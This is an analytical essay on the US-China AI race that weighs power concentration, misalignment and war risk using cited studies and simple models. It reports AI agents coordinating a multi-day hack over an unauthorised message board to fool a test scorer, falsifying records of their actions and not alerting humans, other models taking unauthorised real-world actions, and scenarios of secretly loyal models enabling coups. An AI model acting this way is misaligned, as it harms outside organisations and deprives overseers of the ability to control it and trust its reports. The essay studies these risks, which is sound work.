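*Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (Sourbut, 2023) criticises a newsletter for writing that "China" had tried to keep its access to chips through smuggling and other means. Many companies and people were responsible, and Nvidia, an American company, designed a chip just below the export limit so that it could keep selling to Chinese customers. The same criticism applies to the phrase "America wins", because the most powerful AI could answer to Congress, to the president alone or to the head of one company. Amodei describes AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and *All Watched Over* (2026) asks who would rule that country. It warns that power could become concentrated by default, because ever fewer organisations can afford the largest systems.

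Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a few people could seize a democracy. Like a dictator, the leader of a coup needs soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. A president might replace them with AI systems that obey only the president, perhaps lawfully at first and in the name of efficiency or an emergency. An executive at an AI company might instead make a model secretly loyal to the executive while it appeared to serve customers. The model could pass that loyalty on to the models it helped to build, and the coup could begin once the army relied on them. A small group might also keep a far stronger model to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

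Secret loyalties would be easier to create in a laboratory that had automated its own research. According to *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, dozens or perhaps hundreds of people now have reasonable oversight of each major model release, and several see even a small change. Any of them could object or go to a journalist. A company might replace most of them simply because AI is cheaper, without planning a coup. Only a handful of directors and officials would then know what its models do. An outsider could also seize such a company more easily, because they would no longer need its employees to cooperate.

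AI could protect democracy too. AI auditors could check models for secret loyalties, developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, and armies could buy from several developers so that no single company controlled all their systems. But auditing takes time, and a country in a race has reasons to skip it and to keep its strongest models secret.

Democracy could also weaken without a coup. An article in Lawfare warns that AI policing, which is spreading in American cities, puts power in fewer hands and makes dissent easier to punish. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the possibility that AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break.

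Even a small rise in these dangers at home could offset most of the risk that racing prevents abroad. Suppose one side always wins the race outright, an authoritarian winner always makes its rule permanent, and racing cuts the chance of an authoritarian victory from 10% to 6%. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| | No racing | Racing, same risk at home | Racing, higher risk at home |
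|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian state wins | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Democracy wins | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| Chance that a winning democracy becomes a permanent dictatorship | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Total chance of permanent dictatorship | 19% | 15.4% | 18.2% |

If racing leaves the domestic risk at 10%, it lowers the total risk by 3.6 percentage points. If racing raises the domestic risk to 13%, most of that benefit disappears, and at about 14% all of it does. Small changes in domestic risk matter this much because the democracy wins in most cases anyway.

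Restraint also has domestic dangers, because a government that took control of AI companies to slow them down would gain power over the technology. The calculation also treats the two dictatorships as equally bad. A Chinese leader would at least inherit an existing system of government, whereas an American who had secretly planned a coup would already have shown that they were willing to break the law for power. But the American might have more liberal values, so it is hard to say in advance which ruler would be worse.

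### A prosperous dictatorship that never ends

According to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), few observers twenty years earlier expected China to become a serious technological rival to the United States, because many thought authoritarian countries could not innovate. China has since combined political control with innovation. A permanent dictatorship might therefore be rich. Suppose it cured most diseases and gave everyone a comfortable income, but nobody could ever vote it out.

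Many people alive today would gain from living in this future, and nearly all would prefer it to extinction. If it had 80% of the value of a free future, lock-in would have a severity of 0.2, where extinction is 1. Reducing the chance of this lock-in by five percentage points would then justify adding at most one percentage point to the chance of extinction.

Lock-in under a prosperous dictatorship is much worse if comfort is only a small part of what the future could offer. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, the prosperous dictatorship 10 and extinction 0. If a free society were certain to reach the best future, lock-in would lose 90 points and extinction 100, making lock-in 90% as bad. If a free society had only a 20% chance of reaching it and otherwise also ended up at 10, its expected value would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. Lock-in would then lose 18 points and extinction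 28, making lock-in about 64% as bad. The percentage falls because both losses shrink by 72 points, which is a larger share of the loss from lock-in.

The severity also falls if the dictatorship might end. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) discusses whether to define existential catastrophes by the potential or the expected value they destroy. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapsing might leave the best future still possible while destroying most of the future's expected value. Expected value is better for comparing risks, because it weights the chance of escape by its probability. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* gives one reason to think the chance of collapse might be larger. It argues that automated repression produces cycles of tightening and sudden loosening, which opponents can exploit.

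### A dictatorship worse than extinction

A ruler could also use AI to cause more suffering than any earlier tyrant could. If digital minds can suffer, a ruler might create billions of them as slave labour, or copy enemies and punish the copies for thousands of years. A world that contains far more misery than happiness may be worse than an empty one, in which case the severity scale has to go above 1. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, a dictatorship worth −100 has a severity of 2. Reducing the risk of that dictatorship by one percentage point would then justify accepting an increase of up to two percentage points in the risk of extinction.

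Some people want others to suffer forever. David Althaus describes a survey that asked people in several countries about statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". About 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently supported eternal extreme punishment. Wei Dai had cited belief in divine punishment as a reason to worry about the West, but the survey gives slightly more reason to worry about China.

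Wei Dai suspects that many Chinese respondents answered carelessly, and the researchers' quality checks removed nearly two-thirds of the original 2,980 participants. The researchers reply that their main results were much the same without those checks. Most people who say in a survey that they would create a hell might not build one if they could. But a dictator's views need not resemble the average citizen's, and one person's wish for revenge could be enough to create one. The difference between the two countries is small compared with the difference between having one all-powerful ruler and having none. The survey is therefore a better argument against absolute power anywhere than against a Chinese victory in particular.

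Even a small chance of such a ruler can change the comparison. Suppose a permanent dictatorship has a 95% chance of being prosperous and worth 80, and a 5% chance of being so cruel that it is worth −1,000. Its expected value is 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 26, which raises its severity from 0.2 to 0.74. At a 10% chance of cruelty, the expected value is −28 and the severity is 1.28, so the dictatorship is worse than extinction on average. Loss of control could also have a severity above 1 if misaligned AI created minds that suffered. An AI indifferent to people would have less reason to torment them than a vengeful ruler would, but it might still cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing its goals.

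## The risk of misaligned AI that racing adds

A democracy that wins the race gains little if it cannot control the AI it has built. Racing makes this loss of control more likely by reducing the safety margin. How much more likely depends on how hard AI is to align and on what developers would do with more time.

### How speed uses up the safety margin

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt a simple model of AI safety from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, a developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has developed or deployed so far. Its safety range is the highest level of capability it can develop or deploy safely. Capability research moves the frontier up, safety research extends the range, and the developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

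Suppose a laboratory can safely handle models up to capability level 10 and has built a model at level 8. Its capability research adds a level every three months, and its safety research raises the safe limit by a level every six months. Its models pass the limit after 12 months, at level 12. If the laboratory races and adds a level every six weeks, its models pass the limit after four months, between levels 10 and 11. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that faster capability research doesn't speed up safety research.

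Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers can work with each model for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so they know less when they reach any given level of capability. Some problems take months to find. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into the computer systems of a real outside organisation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered this only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. By then Anthropic had built stronger models.

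Racing also gives developers a reason to move people and computing power from safety to capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an 18-month period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a laboratory puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. If its total computing power stayed constant, safety research would get the equivalent of 0.9 months of that total over the 18 months. If the laboratory stopped capability research for two months and gave its share to safety, safety research would get 1.1 months' worth in those two months, more than it would get in all 18 months at full speed. However, safety researchers might not be able to use so much computing power at short notice.

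Racing also makes a developer less able to stop when a test fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following Carlsmith, call the ability to stop or slow down "capability restraint", and they argue that much safety research loses most of its value without it. A developer gains little from a test showing that its next model will be outside the safety range if it has to release the model anyway. Methods for getting useful work out of a model that may be misaligned also depend on restraint, because they work only up to some level of capability. A failed test can still help a racing developer if its engineers can fix the fault in a few days, so the argument is stronger for faults that nobody yet knows how to fix.

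*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, even if others are careful. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 41%. Racing also encourages secrecy, so a developer may not hear about a danger that a competitor has already found.

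Speed does have one safety advantage, because a fast developer spends fewer months with each dangerous model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which builds up with each gain in capability. A fast developer reduces the first risk but knows less about safety whenever it trains a stronger model. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if what researchers learn in the extra months lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it. Slowing down would probably help if safety research continued at full strength, but not if a dangerous model stayed in wide use and nobody studied it.

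### Two models of cutting corners

Developers may cut corners on safety even if they would hate to cause a disaster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained why with a model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several teams race to build transformative AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing less safety improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*.

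A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if

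> *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The chance of disaster falls as the lead, Δ, grows. It is 1 − Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Now suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*ne*), so every team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

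| | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 80% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they know each other's capabilities. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead. Spying on a rival's laboratories could therefore make a close race more dangerous, although it could also calm a country that had overestimated its rival.

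In this model a larger lead always helps, but the teams can't wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds that option. Two states learn about a risky technology over time, and at any point each can deploy the strongest version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Once a state fully masters the technology, it can deploy it safely. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −*e* if it loses, and 0 if it wins. The enmity between the states, *e*, is below 1, so both would rather lose than have a disaster.

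In a simplified example, the state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits, while rushing gives it a 10% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If its enmity is *e*, winning is better than losing by *e*, and a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0.3, the expected gain from rushing is 0.03 and the expected loss is 0.07, so the state waits. At 0.8, the gain is 0.08 and the loss is 0.02, so it rushes.

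Stafford and colleagues find that a wider gap between the competing states can make a race safer or more dangerous. If enmity is high and the trailing state still has a reasonable chance of winning, a gap is riskier than a tie. The trailing state will deploy technology it barely understands, whereas if it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The leader may rush as well, to win before its rival causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has almost no chance of winning, that state does better to hold off, and a gap is safer than a tie.

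The most dangerous American lead might therefore be a moderate one, large enough to make Beijing desperate but too small to make it give up. The danger also depends on how bad China's leaders think an American victory would be for them. A credible American promise to leave China alone after winning, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would reduce the enmity and give China less reason to gamble.

In the same model, safety improvements can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their strongest version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they hold back. Reducing the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Large enough improvements would make the race safer, and Stafford and colleagues find that even small ones help when the states would deploy their strongest versions anyway.

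### Evidence from the laboratories

AI companies have said that competition can affect their safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer.

Some people inside the laboratories think competition has already harmed safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that several safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in 2024 because they believed commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. OpenAI disbanded the team that year. According to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, the company never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

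These cases mostly concern competition between companies, many of them American. They are good evidence that competition weakens safety work, but weaker evidence about how much a national race against China would add to the risk. If American companies would rush to beat each other anyway, an agreement with China might remove only part of the pressure to rush.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence of how badly current methods of control can fail. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. Thousands of agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment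 problem is getting harder* (2026).

The agents were trying to score well on a cybersecurity test. They had already worked out how to get the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the scorer. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that agents falsified records of their actions, and that some ended their own runs early to help the group. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. The investigators used an OpenAI model to help analyse the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them.

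Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that within six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This forecast is a personal judgment, and it depends on agents continuing to become both more skilled and more willing to deceive people.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found four other incidents in its own records, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but a configuration error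 had connected it to the internet.

None of this proves that racing caused the incidents, since a slow developer can also misconfigure a test. But OpenAI changed its testing, monitoring and research infrastructure after the Hugging Face attack, and with more time it might have made some of those changes beforehand. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve safety. Both companies can therefore still hold back despite competition, at least after a public failure.

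Official ratings of the danger have risen somewhat. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

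METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In Carlsmith's terms, the models were safe mostly because the frontier was still low, so further progress could make them dangerous even if the company's safety methods got no worse. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, though it also judged the catastrophic risk from them to be low.

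### What expert surveys measure

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for their overall probability of catastrophe. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these answers depend partly on the wording. They also predate the incidents of 2026.

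Comparing racing with restraint requires an estimate of how much risk racing adds, and the total risk is a poor guide to that. One researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 90% with racing and 88% without it, while another might put it at 12% with racing and 4% without. The second researcher is much more optimistic about AI but has four times as strong a reason to oppose racing, because they think it adds eight percentage points of risk instead of two.

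An estimate of the total risk sets an upper limit on how much of it racing adds, so someone who thinks the risk is 5% if countries race can't believe that racing adds more than five percentage points. To estimate how much it adds, a survey would need two probabilities from each expert, one under racing and one under a clearly described alternative. The researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so they would probably also disagree about whether racing increases the risk at all.

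### Whether a lead can pay for safety

Defenders of racing reply that a country far ahead has time to be careful. In the Armstrong model, a leader can indeed take more care as its lead grows. But a laboratory that gains its lead by racing spends less time on safety early on, in the hope of having more time for it later.

A laboratory could skip two months of testing on each of three generations of models, then spend the six months it gains testing a fourth. The total testing time would be the same, and the trade would make sense if researchers learn more from six months with the most capable model than from two months with each of its predecessors. Amodei gives a reason to think they might. In 2023, models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so using them to study alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but researchers can learn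 far more from today's models.

Racing now to gain time for safety later also has risks. A model built in a hurry might cause a catastrophe, or pass a hidden fault on to the model it helps to build. The leading laboratory also may not stop when the time comes, because its country may be six months ahead of China while the laboratory is only days ahead of an American competitor. If it paused for safety work and that competitor didn't, it would lose its place in the market. A lead over China is therefore more likely to be used for safety if American companies can coordinate.

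Another reply is that a country can pay for safety and still win, because safety costs so little. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Scott Alexander, 2025) estimates the cost of recent American proposals to make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities. Tests like those of METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1%, and later rules might add another 1%.

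Alexander calculates that the rules would reduce America's advantage in computing power from tenfold to about 9.8-fold, and equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If equal percentage increases in computing power add equal time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

If precautions are as cheap as Alexander estimates, skipping them gains almost nothing in a race, so there is little reason to do it. But the rules in his estimate mostly require companies to look for danger and report it. Companies lose more when they find a danger. If a dangerous model takes six months to fix, the company loses six months, however cheap the test was. Alexander's estimate is therefore a good argument for requiring tests, but it doesn't show that companies would lose little by acting on the results.

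Defenders of racing also argue that safety research needs frontier models. In the earlier example, the frontier left the safety range at level 12 at normal speed. If racing doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, the frontier would still leave the range at level 12, but six months sooner, so racing would add no risk. If safety research sped up by less than capability research, the frontier would leave the range at a lower level.

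Some safety work, however, requires people to read results, argue about them and wait to see how models behave in the world, and passing laws also takes time. A full doubling therefore seems unlikely while humans still have to make the important judgments. Developers would also have to use AI assistants for safety work, and competition gives developers a reason to use them for capability research instead.

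### If alignment is very easy or very hard

Racing adds little risk if alignment is so easy that even a rushed developer would succeed, or so hard that a careful one would fail too. Suppose developers need an unknown number of months to learn how to control the most powerful systems. Racing allows 6 months and a slower policy allows 12. The slower policy prevents a catastrophe only if developers need more than 6 months but no more than 12. The table gives three hypothetical views of how long they need.

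| | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less is enough | 90% | 40% | 3% |
| Between 6 and 12 months are necessary | 5% | 30% | 2% |
| More than 12 months are necessary | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| Risk with racing | 10% | 60% | 97% |
| Risk with the slower policy | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| Added risk | 5 points | 30 points | 2 points |

The pessimist expects the worst outcome but sees the least difference between the two policies. Someone who is unsure how hard alignment is has the most reason to want the extra six months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that, since nobody knows how much work is necessary, it is unwise to choose a policy that succeeds only if little is needed.

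The physicist Max Tegmark has a view close to the pessimist's. In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024, he argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He expects that an American attempt to win would make China race too, and that both would cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively if either built AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

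In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, to reflect the danger, but racing remains the better choice for each. Tegmark's race is different because even a side that races alone and wins gets the worst outcome, so it has no reason to race.

The argument gives little support for merely slowing down. If alignment will take 20 years, a one-year delay barely reduces the chance of catastrophe. Tegmark instead wants countries to build controllable AI tools and to forbid AGI until its developers can give quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of drugs and jet engines must. If everyone complied, the pessimist's risk might fall from 97% to almost nothing. Racing would then add nearly 97 percentage points of risk, compared with two when the alternative was a six-month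 delay.

Tegmark's evidence is that AI companies spend much less on alignment than on capability, that many safety researchers have resigned in protest, and that nobody has published a convincing plan for controlling AGI. The Hugging Face incident makes his worry more credible. This evidence shows that alignment is unsolved, but developers might still solve it in time. If the winner had a 70% chance of keeping control of its AI, the race would be extremely dangerous, but each side might still prefer winning to losing to a rival whose AI was no safer.

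## The risk of war that racing adds

A country that expects to lose the AI race can speed up or attack the leader. It might hack the leader's laboratories, bomb its data centres, or go to war while its own weapons still work. The leader might also attack to stay ahead.

### Three routes to war

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming much stronger. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, although Iraq was years away from a nuclear weapon. In a pre-emptive attack, a state tries to strike first because it believes its rival is about to strike. In June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops near Israel's border, Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt would have attacked.

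An arms race can cause a war that nobody planned, because each side's build-up makes crises, false alarms or first strikes more likely. In 1962, the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range missiles and secretly put shorter-range ones in Cuba, partly to catch up. The crisis that followed brought both superpowers close to a nuclear war that neither wanted.

AI could lead to war in several ways. China might sabotage American data centres a year before it expected them to produce AGI. In a crisis over Taiwan, either side might fear that the other's AI had located its missile submarines, and fire its missiles before the submarines were destroyed. Both armed forces might let AI speed up their decisions, leaving less time to notice a mistake.

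Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a new motive to attack and deterrence fails, meaning they decide an attack is worth the risk. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

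### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War kills people and destroys wealth, so two states that disagree should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fail. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become dominant cannot credibly promise not to use its power against the other later. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, fast shift in power can cause war for this reason even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

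Suppose two states, one rising and one declining, both want something worth 100 points: 10 for control this year and 90 for control in all later years. If they fight this year, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 points in the war, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 points to the declining state. If it waits, its chance of winning a war next year falls to 10%, and fighting then is worth 0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1. It would then have to accept whatever the rising state offered, even nothing. The most the rising state can give it this year is 10 points, far less than 40, so the declining state attacks now.

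A permanent even split would leave both sides better off, with 50 points each instead of 40. The rising state would gladly promise one, but its rival knows that the rising state would gain by breaking the promise next year.

The war happens only because the shift is large. If the declining state's chance of winning next year is *p*, it can get 10 points now and demand 90*p* − 10 later, for a total of 90*p*, which is at least 40 if *p* is about 44% or more. The rising state could therefore avoid war by making concessions if its rival's chance of winning were going to fall from 50% to 45%, but not if it were going to fall to 10%.

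In the AI race, the United States would usually be the rising state and China the declining one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the outcome China would fear "trampling", which means using AI to threaten a country's very survival. They argue that American promises not to do this would be hard to believe. A government that breaks a promise loses other countries' trust, but one with a decisive strategic advantage might not need that trust. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the voters gained from it. A later president might also be more aggressive, or the same president might become more aggressive once domination was within reach.

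But Beijing may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample China. Suppose the two states in the example share the 100 points equally, and the weaker one fears losing its whole share. Its share is worth 50 points and fighting is worth 40, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance of losing everything is above 20%. If China's leaders put the three probabilities at 50%, 60% and 80%, the chance of losing everything is their product, 24%, and they attack. If reassurance lowers the last probability from 80% to 50%, the chance falls to 15%, and they wait. As Patell and Guest argue, a promise can prevent a war without being fully believable. It also has to hold only until China catches up or finds some other source of security.

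The United States could make the promise more believable by building it into its AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the specifications for US models could forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a successor without this rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. The rule would also be of little use if developers could not reliably make models follow it.

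Some advocates of an American lead give Beijing reasons to worry. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points to Amodei's hope that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". Chinese leaders may not care much that Amodei runs a company rather than an army. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

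### The leader might attack first

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The United States might start the war. If it had AGI and China was a year behind, it could be tempted to bomb Chinese data centres while its advantage lasted, an option Gwern considers. Racing would make this more likely by helping the United States get a monopoly that it then wanted to protect. Defenders of racing who count only the risk of a Chinese attack therefore leave out what may be most of the danger.

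A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

A preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. People who hold these beliefs also have the strongest reasons to race.

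### Sabotage and strikes on data centres

A state could try to stop a rival's AI project without first invading. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs, followed by deniable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and tactical nuclear strikes are more severe. The most severe is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. Delaney considers the mildest attacks by far the most likely.

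Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, each great power watches the others' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that might give its owner dominance. The main trigger is AI research that runs without humans, with large numbers of AIs designing the next generation. A worried state would start with mild interference and escalate if its rival continued. Knowing this, neither side would rush to build superintelligence, and both would have a reason to accept inspections.

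A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's dangerous project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argues that MAIM therefore doesn't require a state to know who sabotaged its project. Sabotage can indeed delay a project without the state knowing who was responsible, but a government that wrongly blamed China for Russian sabotage could still retaliate against China.

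Critics object that nobody would know when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that AI progress has no obvious threshold for an attack and that intelligence about it would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat. However, the victim of such a cyberattack would know that its power grid was down, whereas a state watching for automated AI research would have to infer it from spying on a company's software and could easily attack too early or too late.

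Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could still help, because the target would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose less dangerous methods. They add that if it protected them and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions were hostile. But a state might protect its data centres only because it feared the threatened sabotage, and its rivals could then mistake this for hostility.

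The threat might speed up the race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the winner takes everything, each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other can finish its own. A project that expects sabotage has a similar reason to hurry, because if the first superintelligence could protect its owner from attack, the owner would be safest finishing it before anyone was sure enough to strike.

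Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. Not all of that is war, because the United States might just move its computers underground and carry on, but it is a large risk for a scheme meant to provide stability. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

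Sabotage may also become easier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected. The main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which AI could remove. A state that can launch a cheap, deniable cyberattack may never consider bombing a data centre. But it may also attack when it would otherwise have done nothing, and the victim may respond with missiles.

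### Nuclear forces and warning times

The worst war would be a nuclear one. A nuclear power is safe from invasion if, after any first strike, it would still have enough weapons to destroy the attacker's cities. It usually protects these weapons by hiding them in submarines or on trucks. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, raised the same concern as Aschenbrenner, that better sensors might expose them. Even a state that never intended to strike first might want the ability to destroy its rival's weapons as leverage in bargaining, and the rival could not be sure of its intentions.

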